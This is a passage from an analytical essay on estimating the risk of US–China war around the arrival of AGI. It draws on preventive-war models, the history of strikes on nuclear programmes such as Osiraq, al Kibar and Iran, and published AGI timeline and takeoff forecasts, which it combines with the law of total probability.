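Here d is how far its chance of winning will fall once the rival has the weapon, c is the yearly cost of a war to the two sides combined, as a share of the stake, and r is what the armed state would get each year from a war after subtracting its own costs. The left side is the expected loss from waiting a year, and the right side is the gain from that year of peace.

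With a discount factor of 0.95, as before, the first term is 19. Suppose the armed state has a 90% chance of winning now and a 60% chance after the rival succeeds, so d is 0.3, and war costs each side 10% of the stake every year. Then c is 0.2, r is 0.8, and the condition becomes 1.9λ > 0.2. The armed state attacks if it thinks the rival has more than about a 10.5% chance of succeeding in the coming year. If war cost each side 15% of the stake every year instead, c would equal d, and the armed state wouldn't attack even if it knew the rival would succeed next year.

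The hazard rises if λ grows as the programme advances. Suppose the yearly chances of success are 2%, 5%, 9% and then 15%. The armed state tolerates the programme for three years, because each year of peace delays the losses from war, then attacks in the fourth. By then, the combined chance from the first three years that the rival already has the weapon is 15%.

Once both sides have the weapon, the hazard of war in this model falls to zero. That result depends heavily on the assumption that there is only one weapon to get. Under that assumption, power can't shift again, so the two sides can always find a deal. AI would probably keep improving after AGI, and a country that had just caught up could expect to fall behind again.

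Neither the United States nor China has AGI yet, and Bas and Coe find that war is possible even before either rival has a new weapon. A state might attack because it expects to lose the race, or because it expects whoever wins to start a war later. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of getting the weapon next year, its rival has a 15% chance, and being the only one to have it raises a side's chance of victory by 30 percentage points. The state would then expect its own chance of victory to fall by only 3 points, so it has much less reason to fight than a state about to lose a monopoly.

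Bas and Coe think such early wars are rare because governments seldom know what the next technology will do, and most technologies change the balance of power very little. They give the Six-Day War of 1967 as an exception. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes at the time, and some historians think Israel feared an attack on its reactor at Dimona, though others dispute this. The argument is hard to apply to AGI because governments can see that AGI may be coming but have little idea how it would affect the balance of power.

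### Acting on poor intelligence

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that must estimate how far a rival's nuclear programme has progressed through an early stage and a final stage. The state attacks at once if intelligence shows that the programme has reached the final stage, but can relax for a while if the programme is shown to be still in the early stage. Most of the time the state learns nothing new, and its suspicion grows.

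Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of finishing the early stage, and then a 25% chance each year of producing a weapon. After one year without news, the watcher should think there is a 16% chance that the programme is in its final stage. That chance rises to 35% after three years and 45% after five. It never passes 75%, however long the silence lasts, because a programme that had been in its final stage for many years would probably have produced a weapon by then. The watcher may eventually decide that it has waited long enough and attack without evidence. Bas and Coe call the war "mistaken" if the programme turns out to be still in its early stage.

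In the same model, making the final stage slightly quicker reduces the chance of war, because the rival is more likely to finish before the watcher acts. But if the final stage becomes much quicker, the watcher usually responds by attacking earlier, and war becomes more likely. A government that feared a fast AI takeoff might likewise attack while the other side's research still looked harmless.

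Better intelligence raises the total chance of war in most versions of the model because it helps the watcher catch programmes in their final stage, even though it generally makes mistaken wars rarer. The exception is a watcher that starts with poor intelligence and little patience, because it may learn from better intelligence that it has more time than it feared.

These models assume that everyone knows the programme exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a rival that can hide its decision to build a weapon. If the decision were visible, the threat of war would deter it. Because the rival might build in secret, other states may attack on suspicion alone. They find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely its target is to be innocent, because the threat has already deterred most states from building a weapon. Their example is the American invasion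 of Iraq in 2003.

Wars of this kind don't have to start just before a programme succeeds, and may start when no programme exists. American and Chinese AI companies are hardly secret, but a government AI project inside a military laboratory could be secret. Suspicion of such a project could keep the risk of war higher for years, with no obvious peak.

### How much closeness matters

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It statistically links attacks to earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and conflicting foreign policies. The coefficient on violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance is an unlikely explanation,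 but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reproduced the coefficient using the original data and code, which rules out a computing error but doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in new cases.

Rivalries last for decades, so these factors are much better at predicting which country will be attacked than when. The sample also excludes states that already have nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the risk of attack falls once a state acquires them.

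Bas and Coe studied 22 episodes in which a country pursued the bomb, using intelligence estimates of how close each country was to getting it. They count a programme as near success if the earliest date in the estimate's most likely range is four years away or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises their peacetime results. An attack occurred in about 6% of cases where success looked near and 1.9% of cases where it looked far off. Other countries were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success looked near.

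As a weapon gets closer, governments become far more likely to discuss an attack but only about three times as likely to carry it out. The dataset has 219 cases, which must be repeated observations of the same few programmes, probably year by year. If both percentages refer to those 219 cases, the sample contains between four and 13 attacks. Moving two or three of them from one group to the other could greatly change the threefold ratio.

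*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) uses data on military disputes between states from 1945 to 2001 to compare countries at different stages of acquiring nuclear weapons with countries that never tried. The closer a country came to the bomb, the more likely another state was to attack it, especially over territory. The risk dropped sharply once the country had the bomb, though not below the risk for countries that never sought one.

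This is the best statistical support for a hazard that rises and then falls. But a military dispute can be a threat or a brief exchange of fire, and most never become wars. Countries also seek the bomb because they have dangerous neighbours, and they may speed up their programmes when those neighbours become more threatening. The danger could then be a cause of the progress rather than a result of it.

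*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) gives a reason to expect a slower fall. It found that new nuclear states are more likely than experienced ones to respond to a military challenge with force. A government with a new weapon may overestimate what it can do, and its rivals may not yet know what will provoke it. If AGI had a similar effect, some of the added hazard would continue for years after the window closed.

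The record may also understate the peak. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that states can agree to stop a nuclear programme only if a damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and that such deals are most likely when the programme is very new or seems close to success. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and its defence secretary, William Perry, later said that it had been prepared to risk a war. Instead the two countries reached a deal, the Agreed Framework. The data record 1994 as a year without an attack, although the risk of one was probably high.

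### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel carried out the two best-known preventive strikes on nuclear programmes without waiting until a weapon was close. In 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad that was central to Iraq's programme. In 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bas and Coe class both programmes as far from success because neither country had finished a suitable reactor.

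Fuhrmann offers a better explanation. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so a single raid could set back either country's whole programme. Israel also had good reason to attack before the reactors were running, because bombing a working reactor can scatter radioactive material. The best time to attack Iraq or Syria came years before either could have had a bomb.

The Syrian case also shows two governments responding differently to the same target. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb al Kibar. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy but feared the reaction to an attack without warning on a sovereign country. Olmert, whose country was much closer to Syria and had fought it several times, then ordered an Israeli raid. The difference fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about earlier conflict, but Bush's hesitation does not fit their finding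 that fear of condemnation doesn't deter attacks.

A country can stay close to a nuclear weapon for many years, as Iran did. From 2003 to early 2005, according to the sources Bas and Coe use, American and Israeli intelligence put Iran within four years of success. The United States then pushed its estimate back to 2010 at the earliest. Neither country bombed Iran's main nuclear facilities until June 2025, when Israel attacked first and the United States joined in. By then Iran was what Brewer (2026) calls a nuclear threshold state, one that could build weapons quickly if it chose to. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, he points out that this position can deter enemies, who fear pushing the country into building a bomb, but can also invite a preventive attack.

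According to The Cipher Brief, Israel presented its strike as a pre-emptive response to the near-term danger of an Iranian bomb, while most intelligence agencies and nuclear experts thought Iran had not yet moved to build one. Both could be partly right, because a country can be weeks from having enough nuclear material for a bomb and still not have decided to make one.

Iran had also become easier to attack. According to the Washington Institute, Israeli air strikes in April and October 2024 destroyed radars belonging to several of Iran's air defence batteries, including one that protected the nuclear sites at Isfahan and Natanz. With the radars gone, Israel also hit a site at Parchin in October where Iran was believed to be doing nuclear weapons research. In the 2012 model, a fall in the cost of fighting can start a war even if the programme has not changed. If each side's yearly cost falls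 from 0.12 to 0.10, the programme's chance of success has to reach only 10.5%, rather than 19%, to justify an attack, so a state that had tolerated a 15% chance would now attack.

Outsiders could have anticipated this. In February 2025, ExchangeMonitor's *Israel could strike Iran’s nuclear facility in coming months, US intelligence says* (2025) relayed press reports that American intelligence thought Israel might attack in the first half of the year. A forecaster who followed only Iran's nuclear progress might have thought an attack almost as likely in 2024, but one who also followed its air defences would have had a better reason to pick 2025.

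The June strikes did not end the danger either. Just Security reports that President Trump claimed "total obliteration", while the Defense Intelligence Agency judged with low confidence, in a leaked assessment, that the American bombing had set the programme back only by months. Officials in both countries soon gave more optimistic estimates. Just Security's collection on the war covers military operations in both 2025 and 2026. If an attack only delays a programme, the rival still has its ambition and now has a grievance as well, so the danger may rise again as the rival rebuilds.

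### The Soviet and Chinese programmes

Great powers have considered attacking each other's nuclear programmes in peacetime but have not done it. Officials in the Truman administration discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. American intelligence thought a Soviet test was most likely by 1953 and saw a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

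Bas and Coe think this misjudgement helps explain why the United States didn't attack. If American leaders believed they had several more years, they had no reason to go to war yet, and the Soviet programme then succeeded sooner than they expected. Other scholars think the United States held back because a war would have been difficult. It had sent most of its troops home, had few atomic bombs, and didn't know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it with a limited strike. Others argue that Americans would have found an unprovoked attack immoral.

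Bas and Coe reply that the United States rearmed in about two years once the Korean War began, and could have done so in 1946 if it had expected a Soviet bomb soon. This shows that the United States could have prepared for a war, but not that it would have started one. Bas and Coe accept that their model can't settle the matter.

China is a harder case, because American officials in the early 1960s feared that a Chinese bomb was close. President Kennedy seriously considered stopping the programme. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

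The Soviet Union and China still faced such plans after they got the bomb. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during the border fighting of 1969. The Korean War began less than a year after the first Soviet test. Bas and Coe see Moscow's approval of the North Korean invasion, and later of China's entry into the war, as a sign of its new confidence. A great-power war therefore followed the end of the American nuclear monopoly, but nobody started it to stop a weapons programme.

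Neither programme was attacked, but two cases are only weak evidence that the risk was small. If the chance of an American attack had been 50% in each case, there would still have been a 25% chance of no attack on either. A 1% chance in each case would have made that outcome 98% likely.

### From reactors to data centres

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them, whereas the United States and China both have them. This may change how the hazard varies with a rival's progress, as well as how high it is. In the 2012 model, how close the rival is matters only if the expected loss of power is greater than the combined harm war would do to both sides. If the fear of nuclear retaliation raises that harm above the expected loss of power, the hazard stays at zero however close the rival gets. The threefold difference that Bas and Coe found would then have no effect, because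 it would multiply a hazard of zero. It would matter again only if leaders expected to lose their country's independence, or thought that a limited attack would probably not lead to nuclear war.

The fall in hazard after a programme succeeds is also harder to apply to AGI. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and in the 2016 model everyone knows at once when the programme succeeds. There is no agreed test for AGI, and governments may disagree about when it is too late to stop the leader, so the hazard would probably decline gradually. The argument over whether Iran was close to a bomb, after two decades of inspections and spying, suggests that such disagreements could last a long time.

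Data centres may be attacked even though many belong to private companies and serve ordinary customers. Civilian status did not protect Osiraq, a reactor that France had supplied and international inspectors monitored, or the Iranian power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly during the Iran–Iraq War. The number of targets matters more. Iraq's programme depended on one reactor in 1981, while Iran's key installations were later spread over more than half a dozen sites, some underground. If AI computing becomes more dispersed, the last chance to do serious damage in a single attack could come years before AGI, just as it came at Osiraq and al Kibar years before Iraq or Syria could have built a bomb.

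A forecaster can still use the nuclear record to decide how to spread an added risk over time. Suppose she keeps the earlier total of 0.15 but thinks some of the risk falls in the six years before the three-year window. If the yearly rates during and before the window follow the ratio of 6% to 1.9%, the added hazard is about 3.1 percentage points a year during the window and 1 point a year before it. Nearly 40% of the added risk then comes before the window opens, compared with none in the three-rate model.

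The total of 0.15 is still an invented number, and she can't use the nuclear cases to replace it. The yearly rates of 6% and 1.9% are for attacks of any size on nuclear programmes, so she can't treat them as the chance of a war between the United States and China. The raid on Osiraq killed eleven people, far fewer than the 1,000 battle deaths in Clare's definition of a great-power war. To estimate the chance of war, she would need to know how often a strike on a nuclear power's most valuable facilities leads to one, and no state has yet made such a strike in peacetime.

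## Averaging over uncertain arrival dates

Intelligence agencies often misjudged how close a country was to a nuclear weapon, and the arrival of AGI is even harder to predict. A forecaster who wants a single probability of great-power war over the next 20 years therefore has to estimate that probability for each possible arrival date, then average the estimates, weighted by how likely each date is.

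### The law of total probability

The rule for doing this is the law of total probability, which also gave the late commuter her 9.5%. It works for any list of cases of which exactly one will turn out to be true. In the simplest version there are only two: the whole transition window falls within the forecast period, or none of it does. The rule is then

P(war) = p × P(war | window) + (1 − p) × P(war | no window).

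The vertical bar means "supposing", and p is the chance that the window falls within the period. The second case covers AGI arriving later or never.

In the three-rate model, the chance of war over 20 years is 29.53% with the window and 18.13% without it. If the whole transition has a 60% chance of falling within those 20 years, the unconditional risk is

0.6 × 29.53% + 0.4 × 18.13% ≈ 25.0%.

A 30% chance gives 21.5%, and a 90% chance gives 28.4%.

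Two cases are too few if the window can open at any moment and may be only half over when the forecast ends. Let f(s) be the probability density for the window opening s years from now, so that f(s) × Δs is roughly the chance that it opens within a short time Δs after that. For a forecast of T years,

P = ∫₀ᵀ f(s) × (1 − e^(−H(s))) ds + (1 − F(T)) × (1 − e^(−bT)).

The integral adds up the chance of war for every opening date within the period, weighted by the likelihood of each date. H(s) is the cumulative hazard over all T years if the window opens at s, so it includes the ordinary years before and after the window. F(T) is the chance that the window opens by year T. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − F(T), only the baseline hazard b applies. The density can add up to less than 1 over all future dates, and the shortfall is the chance that the window never opens. The dates must be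 those on which the window would open if no war came first, because a war could delay AGI.

H(s) should include only the part of the window that falls inside the forecast. If a three-year window opens 18 years into a 20-year forecast, only its first two dangerous years count, so the cumulative hazard is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 and the chance of war is 25.9%. Only two dangerous years count, too, if the window opened a year before the forecast begins.

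Published timelines give dates for AGI or a related milestone, not for the window. If a forecaster thinks the window opens a year before AGI and closes two years after it, she has to move the AGI distribution a year earlier. AGI that arrives in 20.5 years still affects her 20-year forecast, because the danger starts six months before the forecast ends.

Windows that are still open when a forecast period ends matter most when the forecast is short. If the window is certain to open within 20 years and is equally likely to open at any time in that span, a five-year forecast has a 10% chance of including the whole window, a 15% chance of including only part of it and a 75% chance of including none of it. The chance of war is 18.1% in the first case, 11.7% on average in the second and 4.9% in the third, which comes to 7.2% when weighted by their probabilities. Counting partial windows as whole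 ones would give 8.2%, and ignoring them would give 6.2%. For a 20-year forecast, the correct figure is 28.7%, and the same two mistakes would give 29.5% and 27.8%.

### Why arrival dates matter more for short forecasts

The table goes back to the version with two cases.

| Length of forecast | Chance that the whole window falls within it | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 30% | 21.5% |
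| 20 years | 60% | 25.0% |
| 20 years | 90% | 28.4% |
| 5 years | 5% | 5.5% |
| 5 years | 20% | 7.5% |
| 5 years | 50% | 11.5% |

Raising the probability that AGI arrives from 30% to 90% increases the 20-year risk by about a third, while raising it from 5% to 50% more than doubles the five-year risk. Each extra 10 points of probability adds a similar amount to either forecast, 1.1 points over 20 years and 1.3 over five. But the baseline risk is 18.1% over 20 years and only 4.9% over five, so a similar addition increases the five-year forecast by a much larger proportion.

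People also disagree more about the next five years than about the next 20. Someone who expects AGI in two years and someone who expects it in 12 might both be 90% sure that the transition will be over within 20 years. They would then give the same probability of war over 20 years but very different probabilities over five.

That agreement holds only if the risk of war returns to normal after the window. If AGI ends the risk of great-power war for good, the date also affects the 20-year forecast. A window that ends in year 5 gives an 18.1% chance of war, as before. A window that ends in year 15 comes after 12 ordinary years instead of two, so the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.30 and the chance is 25.9%. The chance is highest, at 29.5%, when the window ends in year 20, because none of the safe years then fall within the forecast.

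A forecaster who believes this, and who moves her expected AGI date from year 15 to year 5, should cut her 20-year estimate from 25.9% to 18.1% and raise her five-year estimate from 4.9% to 18.1%. Both changes come from the same news about AI, so someone who hears only one could easily misjudge whether she has become more worried.

### Current timelines

Recent forecasts of AGI range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different things.

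The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the *AI 2027* scenario, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

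The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median arrival date for AGI was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), a comparison of forecasts by the blogger Jason Lee (2026), reports that the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person costs. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Nobody can tell what would make that prediction true, so it cannot go into the formula.

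Metaculus forecasters fall somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave even odds of AGI by 2030. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
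| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional on 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

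The 2050 median in the last row assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than 50%. This is approximate, because a panel's median answers to two questions don't have to be exactly consistent. Using 50% instead of 40% would raise the estimated chance of war over the 24 years to 2050 only from 25.7% to 26.8%. A bigger drawback of the median is that it doesn't show how likely the experts think AGI is in the next five years.

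The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes no slowdown, a condition that a forecaster can remove with the law of total probability. If she gives the automated researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. Accounting for a possible slowdown therefore changes arrival in 2027 from likely to slightly less likely than not.

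The risk of war probably depends more on when AI research is automated than on when AI becomes affordable for ordinary work. If American AI could do nearly every job but cost six times as much as a person, the high cost would do little to reassure the Chinese government. Someone could therefore accept the Institute's 2050 median and still expect the window to open in the early 2030s.

### How far to trust the new dates

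The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff, was mid-2032. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The forecasters had found that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly.

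The large change came in November, mostly because of a single report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to three times that historical rate plausible. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

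A surprise that large could mean that AI research has accelerated sharply, that the model was badly wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting the new date. Extrapolating the growth in the speedup that technical staff report getting from AI gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Most of the methods point to 2027, but several of them depend on the same few reports about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

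Others who follow the field have moved in the same direction, but not as far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, although he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

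The writer Naam makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests with clear right answers make AI look more capable than it is at messy real work. According to his analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the length of research task that its AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. However, METR's estimate is about Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no data from that company, which has published less detail. The two companies may simply be progressing at different speeds.

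The record of earlier forecasts favours shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' later dates for AGI. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the forecasts he could check covered only a year or two, and many of the later dates are decades away.

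The disagreement matters far more for a five-year war forecast than for a 20-year one. Suppose someone who accepts the November dates gives the whole window an 85% chance of falling within five years and a 95% chance of falling within 20, while someone with much longer timelines gives it 10% and 35%. (All four numbers are invented.) Their chances of war are then 16.1% and 6.2% over five years, and 29.0% and 22.1% over 20 years. A change in expected AGI dates can therefore make a five-year war forecast out of date within a week, even if relations between the United States and China haven't changed.

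### How fast the transition might be

The length of the window is uncertain too. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The model's own estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised them mainly because the model left out automated chip design and manufacturing, which could speed up progress further. Kokotajlo thought it was the best model available but trusted it less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates.

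Later versions of the model are just as uncertain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that the model's published medians for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles, which each forecaster sees only a 10% chance of exceeding, run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The forecasters roughly agree about how long a typical takeoff would last but disagree by a factor of about four about how long a slow one might last.

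These numbers depend on how much AI can speed up its own development. Earlier work by Davidson and Houlden focused on how quickly AI developers learn to achieve the same performance more efficiently, while the AI Futures Project's model focuses on "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In both approaches, the fast cases need a feedback loop strong enough that each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before.

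*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of this loop by r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each new discovery is harder to make. If r is below 1, the rising difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. If r is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as r stays there. An earlier study cited in the paper gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's rate within about a year and a half.

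Several things could slow AI progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, companies have a limited number of chips for experiments, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on chips as mixed and found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit progress. The estimates of r also come from a period when people did most of the research, so they may not apply once AI does it.

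Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For that to happen, a 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms must raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Part of that effect is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The rest comes from better AI helping with the research.

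They found that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on a widely used index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, so progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, although the effect had been growing. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

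Their 15% threshold concerns whether progress accelerates by itself, so it can't be converted directly into a one-year or five-year window. They also point out that AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. That acceleration could look alarming to outsiders but give the AI's owner little military advantage. The best measure of speed for a war forecast would be how quickly AI changes the military balance, which none of these models estimates.

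Forecasters asked about a simpler event gave lower odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much AI progress as 2018 to 2024 did. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, while superforecasters put it at 8%.

### Dates and speeds together

With two uncertain quantities, the forecaster needs the chance of each combination of date and speed:

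P(war) = Σ P(date and speed) × P(war | date and speed).

The sum covers every combination of arrival date and takeoff speed, including the case where AGI doesn't arrive. The probability of a particular date and speed together is P(date) × P(speed | date). Multiplying one person's published distribution for the date by another's for takeoff speed replaces P(speed | date) with P(speed), which is correct only if takeoff speed is independent of arrival date.

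AGI's arrival date almost certainly gives some information about the speed of takeoff. If AI is very good at improving AI, AGI will come sooner and the takeoff after it will be faster. Each run of the AI Futures Project's model produces both the dates and the takeoff from the same set of assumptions. There is another hint of this link in the pilot study. When forecasters supposed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the chance of six years' progress in two rose to 18%. That rise must be from the superforecasters' 8%, since the experts were already at 20%. If AI could do this soon, both an early AGI and a fast takeoff would be more likely.

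AGI that arrives early could also develop slowly, and AGI that arrives late could develop quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a sudden transition to superhuman AI. If AGI arrived early because companies had spent enormous sums on chips, progress might slow when they ran short of money or electricity. If it arrived in 2045, so many more chips might be in use that a new discovery could spread through them almost at once. Over the next few years, though, early arrival seems more likely to go with fast development, because the current case for early dates depends so heavily on AI speeding up research.

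Suppose, for example, there is a 50% chance that the whole window falls within the next five years and a 50% chance that it comes later. The takeoff is also equally likely to be fast, with a one-year window, or slow, with the usual three-year window. If the yearly hazard rises with the square of speed, as in the earlier case, the fast window adds 0.45 to the cumulative hazard and the slow one adds 0.15. The five-year chance of war is then 39.3% if the transition is early and fast, 18.1% if it is early and slow, and 4.9% if it is late.

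| How date and speed are related | Early and fast | Early and slow | Chance of war in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early transitions are mostly fast | 40% | 10% | 20.0% |
| No relation | 25% | 25% | 16.8% |
| Early transitions are mostly slow | 10% | 40% | 13.6% |

In every row, the chance of an early transition is 50% and so is the chance of a fast one, so a forecaster who knew only those two figures couldn't tell which row was right. If all the late transitions finished within 20 years, the relation between date and speed wouldn't affect the 20-year figure, which is 38.7% in each row. It wouldn't affect the five-year figure either if a window added the same total hazard at any speed. The relation matters only when the date and the speed both change the chance of war over the period being forecast.

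Published figures often leave a wide range for the chance that AGI arrives early and also develops fast. Lifland's forecasts of December 2025 gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032 and a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year. Multiplying them gives a 15% chance of both, which assumes that speed doesn't depend on date. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero, if all the fast takeoffs come after mid-2032, to 30%, if they all come before. Anyone with access to the model's separate runs can avoid this uncertainty by using the date and speed from each run to estimate the chance of war for that run, then averaging over all the runs.

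The average also requires a chance of war for every combination of arrival date and speed, and hardly anyone has published such figures. AI might help, since a person would soon tire of answering the same question for 50 combinations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, they did significantly worse.

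The chance of war for each AGI arrival date should include the effect of any rivalry between the United States and China that tends to come with that date. The forecaster needs to separate out AGI's own effect only if she wants to know whether delaying AGI would prevent a war.

### What a median leaves out

Putting only the median date into the model can make the risk of war look too low or too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the window opens within seven years, and a 20% chance that it both opens and closes within five. A forecaster who treats year seven as certain gets a five-year war risk of 4.9%, because the window doesn't open in that period. The correct figure is at least 7.5%, and slightly more if the window might open in years three to five.

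Over ten years, her estimate is too high rather than too low. A window that opens in year seven falls entirely within the period, so she gets 22.1%. But there is only a 50% chance that it opens by then. If it otherwise opened after year ten, the figure would be 15.8%, and the chance that it opens in years eight to ten raises this only a little.

Timeline distributions are also very lopsided. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years earlier, and his 90th percentile was 2085, more than 50 years later. Two forecasters could share his median and still disagree sharply about whether AGI might take until the end of the century.

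Forecasters can make the same mistake with takeoff speed. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a one-year window, a 30% chance of three years and a 10% chance of ten, and the added hazard is 5 points a year at any speed. The median window is one year, which adds a 4.9% chance of war. The average added chance across all three windows is 11.0%, and more than a third of that comes from the ten-year case. If the hazard rose steeply with speed instead, the short windows would contribute most of the risk. In both cases, the forecaster needs the whole distribution of window lengths.

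### A published estimate with a timeline in it

An entry to a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contains one of the few published estimates that combine an AGI timeline with the risk of catastrophe. It separates disasters in which people lose control of an AGI from "non-loss of control" disasters, in which the harm comes from how people use an AGI they still control, for example to engineer a pandemic.

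The paper estimates a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It starts from Metaculus forecasts that don't assume AGI by that date, and adjusts them using a timeline model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 65%. It then divides the 26% according to whether people lose control and whether civilisation could recover.

| | Unrecoverable | Recoverable | Total |
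|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| People keep control | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Both | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

The adjustment applies the law of total probability in reverse. If these catastrophes are impossible without AGI, their overall chance is the conditional chance multiplied by the chance of AGI. With a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, a conditional figure of 26% corresponds to an overall chance of about 17%. If AGI by 2070 were 90% likely, the same 17% would imply a conditional figure of only 19%. The timeline affects the result only through the probability of AGI by 2070. The estimate applies the same 26% to AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069, so it can't be used to tell whether an early arrival is more dangerous.

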